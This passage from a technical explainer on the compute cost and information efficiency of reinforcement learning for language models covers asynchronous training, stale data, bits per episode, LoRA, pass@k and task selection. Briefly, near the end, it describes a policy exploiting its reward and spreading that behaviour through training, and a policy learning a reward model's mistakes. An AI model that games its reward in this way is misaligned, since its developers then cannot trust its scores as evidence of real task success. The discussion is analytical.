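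Generating many answers in parallel speeds up generation, because the GPU can read the model's weights once for all of them. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 and found that tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128. But every unfinished answer takes up memory, because the GPU stores intermediate results for all the answer's earlier tokens (the KV cache). Fewer answers can therefore run together when they are long. Spreading a batch over more GPUs doesn't speed up generation much, since each GPU then has fewer answers to work on.

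Answers also finish at different times. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in their own production runs. In synchronous training, where every answer must finish before the policy is updated, most GPUs wait for a few long answers. Discarding those answers would save time, but it would bias the training sample towards short answers, and on reasoning tasks the long ones may be the most useful.

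Training agents adds delays from their environments. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, report test runs on coding tasks with checkable rewards, where each attempt needed its own sandbox, an isolated computer for running the model's code. In a run with a 235-billion-parameter model, they assigned 192 GPUs to generation and 64 to training. The training GPUs were still idle 30% of the time and achieved 10.5% of their peak arithmetic speed. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the system started more attempts than it needed and discarded 60% of them.

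In another run, the training GPUs were idle 74% of the time. The tasks were too easy, so every attempt succeeded on 55% of problems, which gave GRPO no learning signal. The model's tool calls also rose from 20 to 51 per attempt, which lengthened each episode. When Chen and colleagues tried a third setup with 960 simultaneous attempts, a limit on their account meant that some sandboxes took an hour to start, and the GPUs sat idle.

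PPO also needs extra memory because, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out, it keeps the policy, value model, reward model and reference model loaded at the same time. With 8 billion parameters each, the four models would occupy 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, before counting the gradients and other data that training needs.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. These ranges are assumptions, not measurements, and the article's appendix uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

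The supervised pass in the example takes 16 minutes on one GPU, while reinforcement learning takes 17 GPU-hours, assuming the midpoints of the first two ranges and the chip that Denain and Wu use for their estimates. The gap has grown from 32 times to 64. With the appendix's figures, reinforcement learning would take from 22 to 216 GPU-hours.

At Denain and Wu's price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, 17 GPU-hours cost $26 to $52. Collecting 10,000 human comparisons for the reward model, at a dollar each, would cost hundreds of times as much. A developer using human feedback to train a small model on short answers should therefore budget for comparisons first, and can use extra computation if that reduces the number needed. Computation becomes the larger expense when answers are long and rewards can be checked automatically. At the same prices, the 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning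 for DeepSeek's R1 would cost $220,000 to $440,000, and a program did most of the judging.

### Overlapping generation and training

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by having some GPUs generate answers while others update the policy on finished ones. The drawback is that the finished answers came from an older version of the policy.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, an early test of asynchronous training, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions 40% faster than with synchronous training, with equal final performance. Of the algorithms they tried, online DPO was the most robust to data generated by earlier versions of the policy, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones.

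Long answers make the problem worse, because the policy may be updated many times before an answer is finished. Piché and colleagues dealt with this by updating the generator mid-answer. The generating GPUs pause briefly, load the new parameters and continue from the next token. A single answer can therefore contain tokens from more than one version of the policy, but its latest tokens always come from a recent version.

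Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 GPUs, and it reached a given reward about twice as fast with their system as with a conventional one. The conventional system generated enough answers for 32 updates at a time, and its training broke down when they raised this to 64. They ran the conventional system by modifying their own and partly estimated its speed, so the factor of two is approximate.

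Open-source systems now commonly update the policy while an attempt is still being generated. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes these updates as critical for training on long attempts. The model's developers also discarded any attempt that spanned too many versions of the policy.

When the policy changes halfway through an answer, the KV cache still holds results computed with the old parameters. Some systems recompute it after every update, which is slow for long answers. In agent tasks, the new policy can also end up continuing work that an older one started. This sometimes happened with partly edited code in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, and they suspect that it contributed to the low success rate.

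Hu and colleagues' system, DORA, avoids both difficulties by running several versions of the policy at once. The version that starts an answer also finishes it, while the latest version starts all new answers. As the old versions run out of work, the system reassigns their GPUs.

| Source | Task and reward | Gain over synchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | Following instructions; RLHF | 40% faster, with equal final performance |
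| Piché and colleagues | Mathematics; checkable | About 2 times faster to a given reward |
| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning; checkable | 1.65 times the tokens per second on 64 GPUs, 2.12 times on 128 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony* | Mathematics with tools; checkable | 2.5 times faster to the same accuracy (42 hours instead of 105) |

Larger reported speedups usually apply to generation alone. In production, on 4,096 chips, DORA made generation up to 6.2 times faster. If generation had taken 50% to 80% of each step and nothing else changed, the whole step would have been 1.7 to 3 times faster.

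### The damage from stale data

Importance weighting, the standard correction for answers from an older policy, multiplies each answer's update by the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This is right on average but can be extremely noisy, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's weight is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$.

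Effective sample size measures how many answers are really contributing:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. In a batch of 64 answers, if one has a weight of 145 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 2. The developer has paid for 64 answers, and one of them decides almost the whole update.

Huang and colleagues observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model training on mathematics with answers up to ten updates old. Although they had capped the weights at 8, the effective sample size still collapsed. The policy then changed abruptly, and its reward and its accuracy on new problems dropped. To prevent this, they shrink the learning rate (the size of each update) in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and choose a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. With both changes,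 training remained stable on data up to 128 updates old. The run that took 42 hours used much fresher data, at most two updates old, but even with data that fresh, the cap alone led to a collapse.

The staleness a run can tolerate depends on its learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, without correcting for old data. They varied the learning rate, $\eta$, and the number of updates between refreshes of the generator, $S$. In the main experiment, every run with $S\eta$ of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less stayed stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. A developer who refreshes the generator half as often would therefore have to halve the learning rate to keep $S\eta$ the same. The policy may then need more updates to learn the same amount, which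 would offset some of the time saved by asynchrony.

An unstable run with a low learning rate can improve for a long time before it collapses. In the unstable runs, collapse came after about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}/\eta$ updates, regardless of $S$, which meant 32 updates at the highest learning rate and 320 at the lowest. When Song and colleagues lowered the rate by another 20%, which took the 3-billion-parameter model below the boundary, it trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took twice as long to collapse at a given learning rate, so the constants don't carry over between models. Most settings had only one run.

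Some staleness is avoidable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates that happen while the policy is generating an answer from updates that happen while the finished answer waits in a queue. Shortening the queue makes the data fresher without interrupting answers.

Stale data are a problem for algorithms that assume fresh answers, and a developer can address this by changing the algorithm instead of the schedule. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for stale data matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding while using fewer samples.

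### When the generator and trainer disagree

Even a synchronous system can train on slightly off-policy data. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters, because they use different numerical precision and add numbers in a different order.

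The order of addition matters because computers round. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Many developers also generate answers in an 8-bit format to save time, which presumably widens the gap.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter, using a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a standard generator improved for 280 steps, then its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching generator, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The two runs differed only in the mismatch, so it caused the decline.

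GRPO's limit on step size didn't prevent the problem. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matching generator kept the reward at about 0.93. With the standard generator, the reward fell to about 0.4 or nearly to zero, depending on which program supplied the old probabilities. The programs' probabilities differed very little on average, but for a few tokens they differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. An exact match requires calculations in a fixed order, which run more slowly. A suitable combination of existing corrections gave nearly the same reward.

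*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is more than a numerical fault because noisy updates make it grow during training. It also argues that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer limits the mismatch and keeps training stable. The two accounts are compatible. Rounding differences start the problem, large updates may amplify it, and removing either could be enough to prevent a collapse.

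Nearly all of this evidence on collapse comes from training on mathematics with checkable rewards. RLHF has the same rounding differences, but collapse may be less likely because its answers are usually shorter and its KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift. Huang and colleagues left out the penalty because they found it limited learning.

A training run that collapses still uses up GPU-hours. Song and colleagues recommend finding stable settings with a set of short trial runs, then testing them at the full intended length. The budget has to cover both stages. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These figures cover all of a company's research, including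 pretraining, so they can't be used to calculate the total budget for one alignment run from the cost of its final run. But a developer who budgets only for the final run will probably run out of money before reaching it.

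## Estimating how much a model learns from each attempt

A GPU-hour budget determines how many attempts a model can make, but not how much it learns from them. One way to estimate how much it learns is to count the bits of information each attempt returns. By this count, reinforcement learning looks extremely inefficient, yet it works well in practice.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made an early version of this argument in a 2016 talk. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In unsupervised learning, a system predicts parts of its input from other parts. LeCun roughly estimated that this gives the system millions of bits of feedback per example, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits for supervised learning and a few bits, on some examples only, for reinforcement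 learning. Pretraining a language model is unsupervised learning in this sense, because the model predicts every token in the text.

### Bits per token and bits per episode

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives newer estimates for this comparison. A model that assigns equal probability to about 100,000 possible tokens gains about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Once it has learned how common each token is, it gains about 11. For most of pretraining, the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that the gain is about 3 bits, the same as from learning which of eight equally likely tokens is right.

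In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information from each episode, however long the episode is. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens for a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half. The first row of the table adds a short reply, like the one to the warfarin patient.

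| Episode | Tokens | Most bits per token | Pretraining's 3 bits per token is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 500 | 0.002 | 1,500 times |
| Reasoning problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Long software task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

Ord estimates the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The lower end applies to most training on human feedback, where answers are short.

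Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less under either method. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning. A 32-bit reward could in theory provide 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others, since success or failure nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page hardly ever does.

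Ord still expects a gap this large to have practical effects, and suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrower abilities as a result. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. On this view, reinforcement learning improves the abilities that developers choose to train but produces few of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

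The evidence so far doesn't settle this. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on other subjects, though part of the gain may have come from answer format. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. But Ord's comparison is with pretraining, which covers thousands of subjects, far more than any fine-tuning method.

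### How the pass rate changes the count

An episode returns a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the two kinds of training in a simple case where the answer is one token long and the policy gets it right with probability $p$. A supervised label tells the model the correct answer, and a reward tells it only whether its own answer was correct:

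$$I_{\text{label}} = -\log_2 p, \qquad I_{\text{reward}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Pass rate | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the model would need almost 900 attempts to collect as many bits as one label provides. Patel adds that, if the usual scaling laws hold, each tenfold improvement in the pass rate requires about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to near-certainty takes five such steps, and a result carries more than about half a bit only in the last one.

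A label is at least as informative as a result, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether an attempt matched it. The bottom row seems to favour reinforcement learning only because the first formula measures the surprise of one particular label, while the second averages over success and failure.

At 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token demonstration contains 30,000 bits, but nearly all of them specify wording. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post of short proofs, counts only the bits about what makes an answer succeed, as the researcher Ahmad Beirami suggested. Under simplifying assumptions, a successful example carries $\log_2(1/p)$ of these bits, the same as Patel's label. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a demonstration provides about 10 of them, regardless of its length. That is still far more than an attempt provides.

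Supervised learning's advantage also depends on someone else having already found the answer. If the developer has to find it by sampling from the policy, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that success provides 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per attempt. Reinforcement learning gets slightly more because it also learns from failures, which are the second term of the formula for $I_{\text{reward}}$. Failures supply only 13% of the bits at a pass rate of 0.001, but 71% at 0.9. Fine-tuning on filtered answers discards the failures, so in principle it loses little information on hard tasks and a lot on tasks the policy usually solves.

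When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, sampling more attempts in a group adds fewer bits than the number of attempts suggests. Attempts that reach the same final answer pass or fail together, and at most one of the different answers can be correct. A group with $M$ different final answers therefore returns at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. For a GRPO group of 64 attempts, that is about 6 bits if every answer is different and 2 bits if there are only three different answers. This limit doesn't apply to the warfarin question, where many different replies can be good.

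The reward is the only part of the update that depends on the correct answer, so if the reward is binary, the update contains at most one bit about that answer. A common objection is that a gradient with billions of entries must contain more than one bit. It does, but the rest is information about the text the policy wrote, which it produced without knowing the correct answer.

### Noise when successes are rare

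A low pass rate also makes updates erratic. With a pass rate of 0.001 and 64 attempts, 94% of groups contain no success. Every reward equals the group average, so GRPO makes no update. In most of the remaining groups, only one attempt succeeds. It gets a weight of +7.9, while each of the others gets −0.13. The whole update depends on that attempt, which may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

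One measure of the noise is how much the number of successes varies between groups. At a pass rate of 0.5, a group of 64 attempts has 32 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, or one-eighth of the average. At a pass rate of 0.001, the average is 0.064 and the standard deviation is 0.25, about four times the average. The developer would then need roughly 64,000 attempts to get the same relative noise as 64 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5.

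Patel points out that pretraining has the opposite problem, because its updates are noisiest near the end. By then the model has learned most of what is predictable, and much of the remaining error is chance. Training can't teach a model how a sentence that starts "Bob's favourite colour is" will end, but the model still gets an update from whatever colour the writer chose. Some of Ord's 3 bits per token therefore can't be usefully learned.

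### Why a few bits can go a long way

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, once accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with how quickly reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes noticeably within ten, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten updates.

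Millidge argued in July 2026 that the ratio of signal to noise is what matters, and returned to the argument in September on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The Chinese news report 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") summarises it. On his account, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match every token of a piece of reasoning, so the few bits that matter for success compete with many that don't. A reward carries only one bit, but that bit is about success. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a tutorial written before language models used much reinforcement learning, makes the related point that an agent's efficiency depends on which information it seeks and retains.

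Taken literally, the account can't be quite right, because a successful attempt, like a demonstration, changes the probability of all its tokens, relevant or not. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by explaining that fresh sampling separates the signal from the noise. Suppose half of the policy's replies to the warfarin patient open with a greeting, regardless of whether they mention bleeding. Good replies with a greeting make greetings more likely and bad ones make them less likely, so over many attempts these effects cancel, while the effects on the bleeding warning add up. If a pharmacist's demonstration opens with a greeting, the model learns the greeting and the warning together, because nothing in the text shows which one mattered.

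Millidge also claims that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts does worse than reinforcement learning, and treats this as evidence that the objective matters more than the number of bits. The evidence is mixed. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, most of fine-tuning's disadvantage disappeared when the model had many more correct answers per problem to train on. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, ignoring failures had little effect on how much the model forgot. Both results make sense if the noise comes from reusing a small, fixed set of answers, because repeated training on the same set never cancels out its chance features, such as an unusual number of greetings.

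The useful changes also seem to be few. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning mostly affected a small number of tokens where the model was unsure how to continue. Inserting the trained model's choices at those points into the base model's answers recovered most of the gain in accuracy. These experiments used checkable rewards, but earlier work found that alignment training also changes only a few tokens.

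Millidge concedes that a few bits of information can change a model only slightly, which is an important part of the original argument. Reinforcement learning can't teach a model English from scratch. It needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, and developers increasingly use midtraining to produce one. According to 张, Millidge says midtraining on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final performance. In the same conversation, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, said that the pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. The pass-rate formula suggests that this happens because each success makes further successes more likely, and as successes become common, every batch of attempts carries more information.

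### Training a handful of parameters

If reinforcement learning transmits few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Researchers have tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small addition to each of its weight matrices. The new matrix is

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $W$ is the frozen original, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, sets the size of the addition. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest version (rank 1) has 3 million trained parameters.

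Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports reinforcement learning experiments on math problems with checkable answers. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt the model received at most 320,000 bits. The researchers expected the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 LoRA adapter to be more than enough, and the adapter did match training the whole model. A test on a larger, harder set of problems gave the same result. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

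The lab also calculated that R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without demonstrations, learned at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. The lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run. But LoRA's match with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prove that reinforcement learning transmits less information, because LoRA also matched full supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

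Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters with a method called TinyLoRA. It uses fixed random matrices to turn a few trained numbers into adjustments along the strongest directions in each weight matrix, and all the layers can share the same numbers. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

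The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run had 90,000 attempts, so the model kept almost none of the information that the rewards could have carried, yet it still improved. It also improved on a set of six mathematics tests, most of them harder, where the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 when training changed the whole model.

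Some of the GSM8K gain may be an artefact of how the model formatted its answers, since another evaluation in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2% instead of 76%. The supervised arm trained on solutions from the dataset rather than the model's own successes, so the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of on-policy data. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

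Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the gain, which fits that explanation. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, so we can't assume that training 13 parameters would be enough to teach a model tact.

### New abilities or better odds

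If the information argument is right, reinforcement learning will mostly make a model more likely to do things it can already do. A solution that the policy finds once in a million attempts would provide 20 bits of information, but finding it would take about a million attempts.

Researchers test the prediction with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

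$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can solve only one.

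Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, all with checkable rewards. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

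Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the starting model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a hard competition, the starting model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. Distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@$k$ throughout, as expected if demonstrations bring in information that the model's own attempts lack.

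Yue and colleagues also found that trained models could still improve a lot without gaining new abilities. They compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. With every one, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts.

A smaller experiment gives similar evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely token, and got right afterward. The untrained model solved each problem at least once in 64 samples, with an average pass rate of 23.5%. The paper concludes that short training mainly teaches answer format and other scaffolding, but that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

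Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's abilities if the model would solve it at least once with unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so by that standard it can already write any solution that fits within its length limit. The practical question is how rare a solution can be before reinforcement learning fails to find it.

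Training can make a very rare solution common if its individual steps are not rare. Say a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would probably not solve it in 128 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the full problem 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way. A sceptic could say that the model has only become more reliable at five things it could already do.

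The clearest view of what happens inside the policy comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 if every move in a puzzle was correct and 0 otherwise. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could track the probability of each one.

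On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the policy's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while single-attempt success rose. The experiment shows that training does more than strengthen moves that were already likely, but it is weaker evidence that training finds new moves than it first seems, because a move with a probability just under 5% before training would already turn up in more than half of all groups of 16 attempts.

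Longer or better-organised training may expand what a model can solve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ProRL, a long training run in which the model kept improving on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, expanding what it could solve, but plateaued on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains beyond the base model from choosing problems in a suitable order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The pass-rate formula would put the limit in roughly the same place, since a model learns almost nothing from an attempt on a problem well beyond that edge.

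For alignment, a developer often only wants to make a behavior the model is already capable of more likely. For example, a pretrained model can already warn a patient about bleeding, but the developer wants it to do so every time. This training also makes the model's outputs less varied. According to 张, Schulman observed that models trained with reinforcement learning reuse the same themes and character names in their stories.

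Unwanted behaviour can spread in the same way. If a policy stumbles on a way to exploit the reward once in 10,000 attempts, it would do so about 26 times in a run of 256,000 episodes, like InstructGPT's, and each time would make the behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such behaviour more common.

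### When a reward model gives the score

A reward model trained on human feedback gives graded scores, so it can score one poor reply higher than another. A policy can therefore learn even when all its attempts would fail a pass-or-fail test, which means a developer can start with a weaker one.

The number of digits in the score says little about how much it is worth. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, a score carries

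$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

bits about quality. That is 0.2 bits at a correlation of 0.5, 1.2 at 0.9 and 2.8 at 0.99. Even a very good reward model thus gives only one to three useful bits per answer. For a 500-token reply, pretraining's lead per token would still be somewhere between 500 and 1,500 times.

There is also a limit on the total, because scoring more answers can't add to what the labellers' judgements conveyed. At 4.6 to 18.5 bits per ranking, InstructGPT's 33,000 or so rankings contained at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits about what the labellers wanted, and in reality less, because they often disagreed. (The reward model also knows a lot about language and people in general from pretraining.)

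Each new check of a checkable reward gives the model a fact it may not have had. With a reward model, however, the policy can keep raising its score after it has learned everything the labellers conveyed, and from then on it is learning the reward model's mistakes. A new human comparison adds at most one bit of information, whether the developer uses it for DPO or to update a reward model. Separate scores for each step or token could supply many more bits per episode, if whoever gives them can tell which steps were good.

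## Getting more learning from each attempt

Generating an attempt takes as much compute whether the policy learns a lot from it or nothing. Developers can avoid many useless attempts by choosing tasks of the right difficulty, or by preparing the model before reinforcement learning starts. They can also work out which parts of an attempt were good, or replace its single score with richer feedback. Nearly all the measurements come from mathematics, code and similar tasks with checkable rewards, and only some of the methods carry over to human feedback.

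### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. With a pass rate of $p$ and $G$ attempts, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With a pass rate of 1% and 16 attempts, the probability that all attempts pass or all fail is $0.01^{16} + 0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. In a batch of 512 such tasks, about 7,000 of the 8,192 attempts would have no effect on the policy. The wasted share is the same at a pass rate of 99%, falls to 19% at 10% or 90%, and is almost zero at 50%.

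*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the standard remedy, dynamic sampling. This method discards every group with identical results and samples new tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. Adding it to GRPO, after four other changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is two or three more problems solved.

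Discarded attempts cost money. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure on a task takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%. Published training curves usually plot progress against updates, but there may be five times as many sampling rounds as updates. DAPO's developers say the extra sampling does not necessarily make training take longer, because a synchronous system spends most of its time waiting for the longest answers. But in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling made each step more expensive and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

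Researchers also disagree about how dynamic sampling affects hard tasks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that it amplifies the average penalty for a wrong answer much more than the average credit for a right one. In the 1% example, a right answer is almost always in a mixed group, so filtering leaves its average weight unchanged. A wrong answer is in a mixed group only 14% of the time, so its average weight grows about sevenfold. The paper concludes that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of strengthening the rare right ones. This may overstate the problem, because the positive and negative weights within every mixed group add up to zero with or without the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a simpler objection, that filtering with a fixed group size narrows training to tasks of medium difficulty. It proposes giving hard tasks more attempts instead.

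Predicting which tasks will be useful before generating any attempts would save compute. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes GRESO, which skips tasks based on their past results. GRESO needed up to 3.35 times fewer attempts with no loss of accuracy. KGPS also models how quickly its estimates go out of date, and it cut attempts by 83% compared with dynamic sampling. These are the largest savings from task selection, but they are hard to compare because only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported figures for both how much generation they avoid and how much they speed up the rest.

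Prediction fails when the estimates are out of date. A task that was too hard last week may be ideal now, and if the developer has removed a task for being too easy, nobody will notice when the policy gets worse at it. There are no past results at the start of training, and *ThinkPrior* (2026) notes that collecting them adds to the compute used. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple compromise in which developers measure pass rates again with the current policy between major stages and drop the tasks that have become easy. When training stalled, Zyphra could usually trace the cause to tasks that were too easy or practically impossible, or to faults in the data or checker that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

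A curriculum also puts the tasks in order, usually from easy to hard. The evidence that this helps is weak. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. With the same number of updates, easy-to-hard order did no better than random order, under either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. For example, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic problems of one to five steps raised its score on problems of eleven or more steps from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with a curriculum. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that the best order depended on the task. Easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% for random order), a mixed schedule did best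 on school mathematics, and random order did best on coding.

Random order probably does well because it always includes some easy tasks. The policy learns from those first, and the hard ones become useful as its pass rate on them rises. A deliberate order should matter more when the policy can solve almost none of the tasks at the start. But in Mordig and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the Llama model could already solve 39% of the five-step problems.

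### Preparing the model

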